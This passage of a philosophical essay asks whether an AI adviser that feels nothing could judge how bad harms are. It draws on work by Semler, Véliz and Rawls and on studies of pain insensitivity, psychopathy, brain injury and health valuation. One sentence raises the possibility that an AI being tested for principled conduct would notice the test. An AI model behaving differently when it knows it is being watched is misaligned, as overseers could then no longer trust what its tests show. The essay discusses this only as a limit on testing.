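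Semler has three replies. First, the woman does not lack the concept of red just because she cannot make some inferences. Jackson's Mary presumably had the concept before she left her room. Second, the woman can make many of the supposedly missing inferences. She can learn that blue calms people and which brain mechanisms explain this. She might even work out that people associate red with anger because fire and blood are red. Third, we should not assume that a being without moral emotions would use "morally wrong" incorrectly. A philosophical zombie, an exact functional copy of a human that lacks consciousness, would use the word just as we do.

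The first reply is convincing about the concept of red, but how much the woman misses depends on which inferences she cannot make. A being without emotions could still be an excellent judge of wrongness if the only inferences it could not make were about how guilt feels, but it would be a poor judge if it also could not tell a hurtful joke from a harmless one. The third reply is weaker. Philosophers have stipulated that the zombie does everything we do, including using the word correctly, so the example is little evidence of what engineers could build. Rodogno could also say that the zombie uses the word as we do without meaning the same by it.

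Both can also accept that the comparison is limited, because the woman's device detects red things whatever anyone says about them, and there is no similar instrument for wrongness. The adviser learns from people which acts are wrong, so if they are all mistaken about one, it has no independent way to correct them. It could still notice inconsistencies in their judgements, as people do when they criticise their own traditions.

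### Whether a little feeling is enough

Véliz requires some experience of pleasure and pain, though not of every kind. Semler also argues that this requirement does not fit how people extend their understanding to others. Mel has been sad, but a depressed friend could fairly object if she claimed to understand depression on that basis. Someone who has never been a refugee can still understand that another person's being one matters morally. And we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

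These cases show that a little experience is not enough to understand another person's suffering, and that we can understand it without having had the same experience. They do not show that someone could understand it with no experience at all. We may understand the octopus's case, like that of the bats and the unbearable hum, only because we have suffered ourselves. Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious and that her claim is partly speculative, since nothing yet has moral understanding without consciousness. Her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that the AI systems of that time did not have moral understanding.

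Semler thinks her opponents have to explain why knowing that pain is bad, without having felt any, is not a sufficient basis for understanding wrongness. She thinks they also have to explain how having felt some pain could help someone understand morality more broadly. They could answer the second question by saying that a person who has been hurt has learned what it is for something to be bad for someone, and can apply this to other kinds of harm. The first question is harder to answer. If the adviser could explain its verdicts, apply them to new cases and recognise its own mistakes, an opponent who still denied that it understood might only be using the word "understand" more strictly.

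Semler also draws on Dror, who argues in a 2023 paper that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression because they have more relevant experience and motivation, but that others could in principle learn the same things. For Dror, what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly how the hurt feels. The hospital's adviser needs to know how much a pain hurts, so Dror's distinction would not help if the only way to find that out were to know how the pain feels. Nora's method suggests there is another way, at least for people who can say what they would give up.

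### Groups and artificial persons

A French-language reply to Véliz rejects her claim that only sentient beings can be moral agents, because groups are moral agents too. A philosophy department can want to attract good researchers, although it has no brain and feels nothing. We can often explain a department's behaviour using Daniel Dennett's method of treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We also hold companies and states guilty of wrongdoing. The reply answers the objection that only the members really act by arguing that we attribute the desire to the department as a whole.

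This may be a good argument about responsibility, but it does little to show that a mind without feeling could know about harms. A hospital board knows that pain is bad because its members know it, and they have all felt pain. Semler notes that corporations contain conscious people even if they are not conscious as groups, and wants her argument to cover agents that contain no consciousness.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's view that a person, for the purposes of political justice, is anyone with two moral powers: the capacity to understand, apply and act from principles of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good for oneself. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They do not think current systems have these powers, and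 they expect future systems to have them only if engineers deliberately design them that way.

The difficult part of the first power is acting *from* principles, since a system might only behave as if it cared about them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think Rawls drew this distinction to exclude citizens who obey just laws only while it suits them. The test is therefore whether someone would keep to the principles when she could gain by breaking them. One could check this in an AI system by putting it in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, although they acknowledge that it might realise it was being tested. They treat attachments to other people in the same way. Someone who values her friends usually has warm feelings for them, but in a system without feelings, a firm disposition to give weight to how its friends' lives go could play the same role.

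This is a serious answer to Véliz's claim that beings that do not feel cannot value anything, but it offers only limited support for claims about what such beings can know. A system can be firmly disposed to give weight to other people's flourishing and still be wrong about what makes their lives go well. Rawls's theory also avoids the comparison that the hospital needs. It distributes rights, opportunities, income and other things useful for almost any way of life, partly so that nobody has to compare how well off people feel. An artificial citizen could understand and apply Rawls's principles perfectly without knowing whether a year of severe pain is worse than the loss of a hand.

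### When to prefer a judge who can feel

Semler thinks we should sometimes prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), she argues against the principle that there is never any reason to do so, which she calls Indifference. Her thesis develops the argument with two cases, assuming that a human and a machine would be equally competent in each. In the first, a mechanic decides whether to move a customer up the queue because she needs to get home to her sick cat. Semler thinks it does not matter whether the mechanic is a human or a machine, as long as the mechanic considers the request properly. In the second, she thinks a human should be the military commander who decides whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her.

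Her explanation is that machines without consciousness differ from us in two ways that sometimes matter. They have no feelings, and she assumes they have no interests that we could wrong them by ignoring. A soldier and her commander should trust each other and feel that they are in it together, which such a machine could not do. We also expect the commander to feel the weight of the decision and to live with it afterwards. If the commander recklessly sent the soldier to her death, reprogramming the commander would not be enough.

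Semler applies the same reasoning to juries. A machine might be more impartial than a human juror, but it could not be one of the defendant's peers, because it could never be in the defendant's position. She thinks the need for a human doctor depends on the circumstances. A patient who needs a single screening may have no reason to prefer a human doctor, while a patient who needs years of treatment may want one who can share the gravity of her illness.

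The premises are about relationships and how people hold one another responsible. They are not evidence that the human judges are more accurate, since Semler assumes that the judges are not more accurate. But the premises could give the hospital a reason to have a human manager tell the man that he will lose his hand, even if the adviser correctly judged that the woman's pain would be worse.

In the thesis, Semler makes a stronger claim about existing AI systems, which she does not regard as agents. She argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because what ought to be a moral action then becomes mere behaviour. The hospital could try to avoid this by letting the adviser recommend and the manager decide. But if the manager simply does what it recommends, she is in the position of the medical student who refused only because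 her friend told her to. To do better, she would have to ask the adviser for its reasons and test them on cases it had not mentioned. She might then understand why the woman's pain was worse, even if the adviser did not.

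## People who lack pain or moral feeling

Everyone who could take part in an experiment has felt something, so psychologists cannot test anyone just like the hospital's adviser. But some people have never felt bodily pain, and others feel little guilt or sympathy. If judging harms requires one of these feelings, people without it should judge harms less well than everyone else.

### People who have never felt pain

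In congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, the nerve fibres that usually carry pain signals do not work properly. People with the condition feel no pain from an injury, whereas people with asymbolia feel a sensation but do not mind it. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied twelve people with the condition in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). Neurocritic (2006) reports in *Misery and Empathy* that none of the twelve grimaced at or pulled away from hard pinches, long pinpricks or a temperature of 50 °C.

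The patients and a larger comparison group judged other people's pain in three ways. They read descriptions of events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt. They judged pain from facial expressions. They also watched clips of accidents, including a boxer spraining his ankle and a gymnast falling from a bar, in which they could not see the victim's face or hear a cry.

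The patients' ratings of the described events did not differ from other people's, and the patients were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched the accidents, they rated them as significantly less painful than the comparison group did, disagreed more with one another, and felt less aversion.

Defenders of knowledge by description would predict the first result. But twelve people are too few to rule out a small difference, and the words "without a painkiller" already suggest pain. The patients had also spent their lives hearing what hurts. With the accidents, they had to work out the pain from the event alone. The hospital's adviser might similarly do well with a patient's own account of an injury, but badly with a report saying only that a man fell four metres onto concrete.

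The patients' disagreement with one another suggests that some of them were guessing how much the boxer's ankle hurt. Nobody asked the boxer himself, so the researchers could only compare the patients' estimates with those of people who feel pain. Those people might have exaggerated, but most of them had probably twisted an ankle themselves.

All the participants also filled in a questionnaire about emotional empathy, the tendency to feel what others are feeling. The two groups had similar scores. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but the comparison group showed no such relationship. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people can recognise and empathise with others' pain without a normal experience of pain themselves. But they thought that people without this experience might greatly underestimate others' pain, especially when there are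 few emotional cues, unless they are empathic enough to compensate.

That is a natural reading, because someone who has broken a wrist can remember the pain whether or not she is sympathetic, while someone who has never been in pain has to find out what it is like in some other way. But the study found only a correlation. Perhaps patients who had spent years asking other people how they felt became both more empathic and better informed.

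A second study looked for this other route in the brain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned thirteen patients and thirteen other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. According to a popular theory, we understand another person's pain by simulating it in our own pain circuits. Danziger told Science News, in *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, that his team had expected a huge difference between the groups. But the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which respond to a person's own pain, were active in both groups.

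The researchers suggested that these regions were responding to how upsetting the sight was. The same regions also respond to grief and social exclusion, which the patients could have experienced. Activity in these regions still correlated with bodily arousal only in the comparison group. The patients' empathy scores, unlike those of the comparison group, correlated with activity along the midline of the brain, in areas that people use to take someone else's perspective. Danziger called the patients' empathy "far from automatic" and thought they might be relating the injuries to emotional pain of their own. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* cautions that a brain that has developed without pain may be organised differently from other brains.

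These studies test whether a knower must have felt bodily pain. It seems that someone who never has can still know that an injury hurts, and roughly how much, if someone describes it or she can see the victim's face. The studies cannot test whether a knower must have felt anything bad, because the patients had presumably been lonely, frightened and sad. In this they resemble the seasick woman, who has never been in pain but knows from experience why suffering is bad. The results for empathy suggest that the patients relied on such feelings, which the adviser lacks. No one asked the patients to compare pain with another kind of harm.

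### Psychopaths and moral rules

Psychopaths can feel pain, but they tend to lack remorse and sympathy. Clinicians usually identify them using the Psychopathy Checklist, which covers emotional shallowness and impulsive or criminal behaviour. If knowing that harms matter requires caring about the victims, psychopaths should be bad at telling right from wrong.

James Blair's 1995 study seemed to show that psychopaths have trouble distinguishing moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people learn this distinction as children. They understand that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant would be fine if the restaurant allowed it, but that hitting a waiter would still be wrong. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* recounts that he had expected the psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions, but they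 treated conventions as moral rules. When they explained their answers, they were also less likely than the other patients to mention that someone would get hurt.

An inmate who hopes for release has a reason to condemn everything, even something as minor as wearing pyjamas. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, raise two further doubts. Blair's stories were written for children, and in a later study young people with psychopathic tendencies made the opposite mistake and tended to judge most things permissible. It is unclear how one emotional deficit could produce both patterns.

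In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove prisoners' incentive to call every act morally wrong. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the listed acts were morally wrong and the other half broke only a convention, then asked them to sort the acts. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted them.

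Neil Levy replies in *Psychopaths and blame* that telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group made the task easier. He reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and suggests that intelligent prisoners could have picked up the pattern in how other people use the word "moral". He also notes that the part of the checklist that measures emotional deficits did predict worse performance. Levy thinks that prisoners who could not work out the answer through intelligence had to rely on their own moral judgement, which their lack of feeling impaired.

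The adviser would also be picking up the pattern in how people talk. That may be good enough if the hospital wants to know which acts people count as moral wrongs. But neither picking up the pattern nor sorting the act into the right group shows that someone knows why hitting a waiter is wrong. Blair's finding about explanations bears more directly on that, though it comes from very few people, and someone who does not mention the victim's pain may not think it worth mentioning.

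Cima and her colleagues used moral dilemmas, which have no standard answer that a prisoner could have memorised. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which suggests that the psychopaths' emotional responses were weak. Each man answered the question "Would you do this?" for 21 dilemmas. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and fourteen involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

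Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to cause harm personally. Among 672 Dutch speakers who took the test online, the average approval rate was 75% for the impersonal harms and 37% for the personal ones. All three groups of men showed the same tendency and did not differ significantly in how often they said yes. Like the others, the psychopaths were less willing to hurt someone for their own benefit than to save other people. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right but do not care.

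The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The psychopaths said yes more often than the others in 8 of the 11 dilemmas about saving other people, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. With only 14 psychopaths, gaps of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Also, "Would you do this?" asks people to predict their actions, which may differ from their moral judgments. A man can think it wrong to push someone off a bridge and admit that he would do it, or think it right and know that he would lose his nerve. The researchers also asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. Again the groups did not differ significantly, but anyone who has been to school knows the expected answers to these questions.

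Results seem to depend on whether people are asked what they would do or what is acceptable. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits made different choices about what they would do in a dilemma but did not differ in their judgements about what was acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a third question, which is what society would find acceptable. An online study that compared this question with the personal one suggests that people with more psychopathic traits differ somewhat in both their own standards and their understanding of other people's.

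Later work has mostly found that the differences are small. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that recent studies had failed to show consistent deficits in psychopaths' explicit moral judgements. However, their own experiment found that psychopathic prisoners judged it more permissible to harm someone by accident. An accident involves no bad intention to condemn, so the main objection is to the harm itself, and perhaps the psychopaths gave that harm less weight. A later meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues, summarised in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements.

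So a person who cares very little about victims can usually still tell that it is wrong to hurt them. This is fairly good evidence that someone can know a harm matters without caring about the person who suffers it. It is much weaker evidence that they can know how much the harm matters, because few of these studies asked anyone to compare one injury with another. We can infer almost nothing from it about a mind without affect, because psychopaths get angry and enjoy things, they know what a punch feels like, and other people taught them the word "wrong". In these respects, they are more like the torturer who knows what hurts than like the adviser.

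### Brain injury in adulthood and in childhood

Unlike psychopaths, who may never have had normal moral feelings, adults who injure the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobes) may have had them for decades. After the injury, they tend to show little empathy, guilt or embarrassment, though their intelligence may be unaffected. They come close to the case of a knower who once felt something and no longer does, which the imaginary philosopher's table allows for.

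In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain, and to two comparison groups of twelve people each. The patients judged most dilemmas normally, but they were more likely to say they would commit a terrible act to save several lives, such as smothering a crying baby when that is the only way for people hiding from soldiers to survive.

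According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on brain injuries, such patients also decide faster in these dilemmas and sweat less. They tend to judge actions by their results and neglect intentions, so they judge accidental harm and failed attempts at harm abnormally. A patient who sees little wrong with an attempted poisoning because the victim survived has missed part of why it was wrong, even if he knows exactly how bad her death would have been.

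*The role of social cognition in decision making* gives a reason to doubt that, without the horror, these patients had only the arithmetic to go on. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The same patients turned down unfair offers more often than other people did, although this cost them money. They seem to have reacted too strongly to unfairness, which would be surprising if they had lost their feelings. The games involved real money, whereas smothering the baby was hypothetical, so the two results may not be comparable.

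Cima and colleagues suggest that something other than emotion may decide whether an act is wrong, while emotion adjusts how wrong it seems. Patients with brain damage would then still see smothering the baby as bad, but less bad than other people do, so the lives saved would more easily outweigh it. If this is right, losing one's feelings would impair the ability to weigh harms more than the ability to recognise them. But this is speculation, and the experiment cannot show that the patients weighed harms worse, since many philosophers without brain damage also think that one ought to save the larger number.

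In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that people who suffered the injury as children were more likely than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for personal gain, while patients injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as other people did. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes an earlier report by Anderson and colleagues on two adults, aged 20 and 23, who had suffered the injury in early childhood. Both lacked empathy and behaved amorally. The same review cites evidence that earlier damage tends to impair intellect less but social and moral reasoning more.

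This looks like the difference between Johnston's old chef, who has lost his sense of smell but still has his recipes, and a cook who could never smell. The adults had learned what matters while their feelings were intact and could still use that knowledge, whereas the children had to learn it after the damage. On this reading, a person needs moral feeling to learn about harm but can then manage fairly well without it.

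Other explanations are possible, and with very few patients it is hard to tell which is right. Damage to this region can also make people insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, and *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that, after an injury before the age of 16, attempts to correct bad behaviour may fail repeatedly. A child who does not learn from being told off will miss many moral lessons, whatever he feels about other people. Someone who approves of hurting a stranger for money may also be reporting what he wants while knowing that others would call it wrong.

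The comparison tests whether a person has to be able to feel while he is learning or only while he is judging. It favours the first, at least for human beings. It is weaker evidence against the adviser, which has never felt anything but learns in a different way, from thousands of written accounts. Children learn largely from scoldings, friendships and the sight of somebody crying, and a child who responds abnormally to these may have no other way of learning the same things. The injured children show what happens when this usual method fails, so they are a poor guide to how well a different method could work. They also cannot show that a mind could start from no feeling at all, since even they had felt pain and pleasure.

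### Kennett's argument from autism

Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that empathy is not what makes someone a moral agent. She described both autistic people and psychopaths as lacking empathy. Yet many autistic people think hard about what they ought to do and try conscientiously to do it, while psychopaths are indifferent, so lack of empathy cannot by itself explain what is wrong with psychopaths. Kennett thought the difference was a concern to act on reasons, which can lead someone to see that other people's interests count without sharing their feelings. Kant held a similar view of moral motivation.

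The argument depends on the claim that autistic people lack empathy, and critics think this claim conflates two kinds of empathy. Semler reports that Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, which involves feeling something of it oneself. According to the psychologist Adam Smith, autistic people have low cognitive empathy and high affective empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse. An autistic woman may fail to notice that her friend is upset, but be very distressed when she finds out. Aaltola therefore concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy, which is nearly the opposite of Kennett's conclusion.

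Semler answers that this does not follow either. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand moral concepts but choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to act on them. Even if they are not moral agents, one of their other deficits could be the reason. This seems right, because we cannot tell which difference matters by comparing two groups that differ in many ways.

Smith's account is a generalisation about people who vary widely. Some researchers attribute the empathy problems of some autistic people to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Alexithymia is common but not universal among autistic people, and it also occurs in others. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links alexithymia to the same kind of answer Koenigs's patients gave. Damian Milton, who is autistic, has argued that the failure to understand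 is often mutual, since people who are not autistic are also bad at reading autistic people. If so, a test in which only one group has to interpret the other will make a shared difficulty look like a defect in that group.

Kennett's example might still show that a person can judge well without being quick to sense what others feel. The autistic woman may have to be told that her friend is upset, but she can then work out what would help. This is weak evidence that the adviser, which also has to be told when someone is suffering, could judge well. But the example doesn't test whether good judgment requires feelings, because autistic people have been hurt, bored and happy like anyone else. If Smith is right, the woman may even feel her friend's distress more strongly than most people would, whereas the adviser feels no distress at all.

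## Whether having suffered a harm helps in weighing it

Someone can comfort an upset friend without knowing exactly how upset he is, but a hospital that can help only one of two patients has to know which harm is worse. People who have suffered such harms seem like the obvious people to ask. Health economists have often asked people with a condition how bad it is. They have also asked people who used to have it and people who have only read about it, and the groups do not always agree.

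### Trading years of life for health

Many of these studies use the time trade-off, the method by which Nora, the economist who has never felt pain, compared pain with the loss of a hand. The method gives full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0. If someone judges ten years with a condition to be as good as x years in full health, each year with the condition has a value of x/10, a loss of 1 − x/10.

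Health services multiply such values by time to compare treatments, and the result can depend on whom they ask. *Decision-making strategies* cites Sackett and Torrance's study of dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Dialysis patients valued their lives at 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. Suppose a hospital can treat Ana or Ben, but not both. Ana will die now unless she gets dialysis, which would keep her alive for ten years. Ben is already on dialysis and has ten years to live, and a transplant would let him spend them in full health.

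| Whose values | A year on dialysis | Gain from Ana's dialysis | Gain from Ben's transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.56 | 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 | 10 × (1 − 0.56) = 4.4 |
| Healthy people | 0.39 | 10 × 0.39 = 3.9 | 10 × (1 − 0.39) = 6.1 |

The patients' values favour Ana, and the healthy people's values favour Ben. A low opinion of life on dialysis makes a cure look more worthwhile, but keeping people alive on dialysis less so. So a hospital that used the healthy people's values out of sympathy for patients might end up letting some of them die.

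The answers also depend on things other than how bad a condition is. Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2021), in *Time trade-off with someone to live for*, note that some people consider other parts of their lives. A father of small children, for example, might refuse to give up even one year. Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013), in *Time to tweak the TTO*, found that different versions of the task gave different values, and that the length of time in the question affected which aspects of health mattered most to people. Small differences between two groups' answers may therefore mean very little.

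### Current patients, former patients and everyone else

A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Boyd (1990) and four colleagues asked five groups to value life with one: patients who had colostomies after rectal cancer, patients who had received radiotherapy instead, doctors who specialised in the disease, and two groups of healthy people. According to *Decision-making strategies*, patients with colostomies gave a value of 0.92 and patients without them gave 0.80. These are losses of 0.08 and 0.20 from 1, so the patients without colostomies thought having one was two and a half times as bad.

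Gaps this large are not typical. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) reports a meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout of 30 studies that compared patients' values with those of the public, health professionals or people who stood in for patients. Patients gave higher values, but the average difference was small (a fifth of a standard deviation). When measured with the time trade-off, the difference was 0.05. An earlier meta-analysis by Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (2006), found no significant difference.

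The size of the gap seems to depend on what people are valuing. In 22 of the time trade-off comparisons, patients and others both valued a written description, and they differed by only 0.02. In the other three, patients valued their own health while the others valued a description, and the gap was 0.24. Peeters and Stiggelbout warn against drawing conclusions from such small samples. But if the contrast is real, having been ill makes little difference to how people judge an illness from a written description. This is encouraging for the hospital's adviser, which knows harms only from descriptions, but those descriptions may leave out much of what patients know about their own lives.

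Contact with patients may make up for some of this. On a simple rating scale, the public gave lower values than patients did, but professionals and stand-ins did not. Peeters and Stiggelbout think this is probably because professionals and stand-ins have experience with patients. Even so, professionals can be wrong about what makes a condition bad. In *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy-related problems*, 156 professionals picked the seven problems, out of seventeen, that they thought most harmed patients' quality of life. Most of the group's choices matched a score based on patients' own answers. But 124 professionals chose how often the bag needs changing, which is not in the score, and only 47 chose stool consistency, which is part of it.

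Former patients are the most interesting group, because they have suffered the harm and no longer do. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had an operation that restored normal bowel function. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than the current patients did. They may have forgotten how well they coped, or the people who hated their colostomies most may have been keenest to have them reversed. *Time after ostomy surgery and type of treatment* found that patients' quality of life had improved in several respects three to five months after surgery, so someone who had a colostomy only briefly might also remember mainly the worst part.

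If having lived with a colostomy were enough to know how bad it is, these two groups should roughly agree. Either at least one of them is wrong, or they are answering different questions.

### Why healthy people expect worse

One explanation is that patients adapt in ways healthy people do not foresee. Someone who imagines dialysis may picture the first week, while a patient may be describing her third year. Another explanation is that healthy people focus too narrowly on what the illness would change. They think of the needles and the machine, and forget the parts of a patient's life that continue, such as watching football and quarrelling with her sister.

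Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe work by Ubel and colleagues in which healthy people made less gloomy predictions after exercises that drew their attention to how people adapt. Ubel and colleagues concluded that unforeseen adaptation was the better explanation. On either explanation, healthy people are mistaken about what life with the illness is like. An adviser could avoid the mistake by reading what patients wrote in their third year as well as in their first week.

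It is harder to say who is mistaken if patients have lowered their standards. A woman who rates her health at 8 out of 10 may now mean by 8 what she used to mean by 5. Researchers call this response shift. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *It must be awful for them*, found that people's ratings of a condition depended partly on how their own health compared with it. Two people could therefore agree completely about what an illness is like and still rate it differently. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the reported differences between patients and the general population come from measurement methods.

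The time trade-off avoids part of this problem because it measures what people would give up, not how many points they would award. But a patient's wants may change as well as her use of numbers. If she loved travelling and no longer wants to travel, she may be sincerely unwilling to trade even one year of life for the chance. No survey can settle whether she has still lost something, or whether the contented girl whose parents kept her out of school has.

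Someone who sees only patients' overall ratings can also miss their bad hours. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, 156 dialysis patients answered an automated telephone questionnaire four times a day for a week. Many were more tired and in a worse mood after dialysis. This does not prove that patients overvalue their lives, since they may well take those hours into account in their overall ratings.

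### Judging while in pain, and afterwards

The surveys compare people with different histories, so it is hard to tell how feeling a harm affects people's judgment of it. Nordgren and colleagues (2011) varied what people felt while they judged. In the four experiments in *What Constitutes Torture?*, people feeling a mild version of the pain an interrogation method causes were more likely to call the method torture, or unethical, than people who were not in pain. Psychologists call this an empathy gap, in which people tend to underestimate the influence of a feeling they are not currently having, even if they have had it many times.

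The difference does not by itself show which group was right, since comfortable people may underestimate the pain of torture and people in pain may overestimate it. Present pain could be especially misleading when someone has to compare harms of different kinds. A hospital manager with a bad back might appreciate the woman's year of chronic pain better than his colleagues do. He might then favour her over the man who will lose a hand, simply because nothing is reminding him what losing a hand is like.

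People who have got through a hardship can be less sympathetic than people who have never faced it. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, first showed this with 54 people who had signed up to plunge into icy water. They read about Pat, who had wanted to plunge but could not bear the cold and went home. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had not yet plunged rated their compassion for Pat at 4.6 on average, and people who had plunged within the past week rated theirs at 3.5. Those who had plunged also felt more contempt for him.

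Perhaps they had simply learned that the water was not so bad. To test this, Ruttan and colleagues gave students an exhausting memory test and told them about an employee who had become too tired to finish it. Students who were still tired from the test rated the employee's competence at 54 out of 100. Those who had never taken it gave 47, and those who had taken it a week earlier gave 42. If people were harsher only because they had learned that the test was easy, the tired students should have been harsh too.

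A third study found the same order among people who were unemployed, those who had never been unemployed, and those who had been unemployed but found work. They read about a man who gave up looking for a job and began selling drugs. Those who had found work felt the least compassion for him. They also thought unemployment was easier to overcome, rating its difficulty at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who had never been unemployed and 5.5 for the unemployed.

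Ruttan and colleagues explain this by the limits of memory. A divorced woman can remember what happened and that she had never been so distraught, but she cannot feel that distress again at will. She also knows that she got through it, so when a coworker breaks down over his divorce, she may wonder why he can't do the same.

This harshness has limits. In a fourth study, people who had been bullied felt less compassion than others for a bullied student who lashed out violently, but slightly more for one who endured the bullying. When a student was violent out of grief for a brother or sister, having been bullied made no difference. People generally do not expect this harshness. Of 112 people asked which teacher the violent student should go to for leniency, 99 chose one who had overcome bullying over one who had never experienced it.

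Most of these results concern blame, and a person can despise Pat for going home while knowing exactly how cold the water was. The unemployment question comes closer to measuring how bad people think a harm is, but the people who had found work may have had an easier time than those still looking. Even so, in both the memory test and the unemployment study, people who were having the experience agreed more closely with those who had never had it than with those who had been through it. If people now suffering a harm are the best judges of it, having suffered it in the past may make someone a worse judge.

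These results count against the imaginary philosopher's view that a person needs to have felt a harm to know how much it matters, but they don't refute it. They show that having felt a particular harm can fail to help someone weigh it. Everyone in these studies had been cold, tired and disappointed at some time, so the results don't show how someone who had never felt any harm would judge.

### Misremembering pain

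People can also be wrong about how much something hurt them. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for a minute. In a separate trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for another thirty seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 volunteers chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

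Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found something similar in patients who had a colonoscopy. Their memory of how bad it was depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it lasted.

Nora's ranking of pains relies on people who have had two different pains and remember both. If kidney stones tend to stop suddenly at their worst and migraines tend to fade, these people may exaggerate the difference between the two. An economist who had experienced both would have the same problem if she relied on her own memory.

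Memories of general health seem to be unreliable too. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* compares two ways of measuring change in older hospital patients' health. A researcher can subtract a patient's earlier rating from her later one, or ask her at the end how much she has changed. The two results differed by an average of 0.363 on a scale like that of the time trade-off, but by only 0.021 after the researchers adjusted for patients' misremembering of their earlier health. So some of what looks like a change in standards may be a failure of memory.

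The adviser has no memories of pain to mislead it, but many of the accounts it has read were written from memory and will contain the same errors. It could correct some of these errors by comparing what patients wrote afterwards with what they told a nurse at the time.

### Asking a stranger

Another person's report can be more useful than imagination, even for predicting one's own feelings. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) describes an experiment led by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a man. Some saw his photograph and a profile with details such as his hometown and favourite film. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's predictions were much more accurate.

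In the other experiment, students predicted how they would feel if another student criticised their personality. Those who knew only how a stranger had felt on receiving the criticism predicted more accurately than those who had read the criticism itself. In both experiments, people believed that the description would be more helpful than the stranger's reaction, even after predicting poorly with it.

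Gilbert and his colleagues, quoted in Bownds's *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), explain that people mispredict their feelings mainly because they imagine events inaccurately, and that relying on someone else's report avoids having to imagine the event. They think this works because people react more alike than they suppose. Nearly everyone, for example, prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies. Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette that an alien who knew all the likes and dislikes of one human being would know a great deal about the whole species.

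The hospital's adviser is rather like this alien, except that it knows the likes and dislikes of thousands of people. It could have matched the women's success by repeating the stranger's number, without knowing what it is like to enjoy anything, so the experiments cannot show that it would understand the number.

The experiments were also small. Only 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a date, and 88 students took part in the second experiment. Nobody had to predict anything worse than an unflattering description. Gilbert and his colleagues also say that a stranger's report is a worse guide than imagination when people differ a lot and imagine fairly accurately. If the man in the hospital is a pianist, he may predict what losing a hand would mean to him much better by imagining it than by relying on the average amputee's rating. Strangers' reports also can't help with a harm that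 nobody has yet suffered.

### What would make a weight correct

John Stuart Mill thought that only people familiar with two pains can tell us which is worse. But the current and former colostomy patients have all lived with and without a colostomy, and they disagree. We need to know what they are trying to get right before we can say which group to believe.

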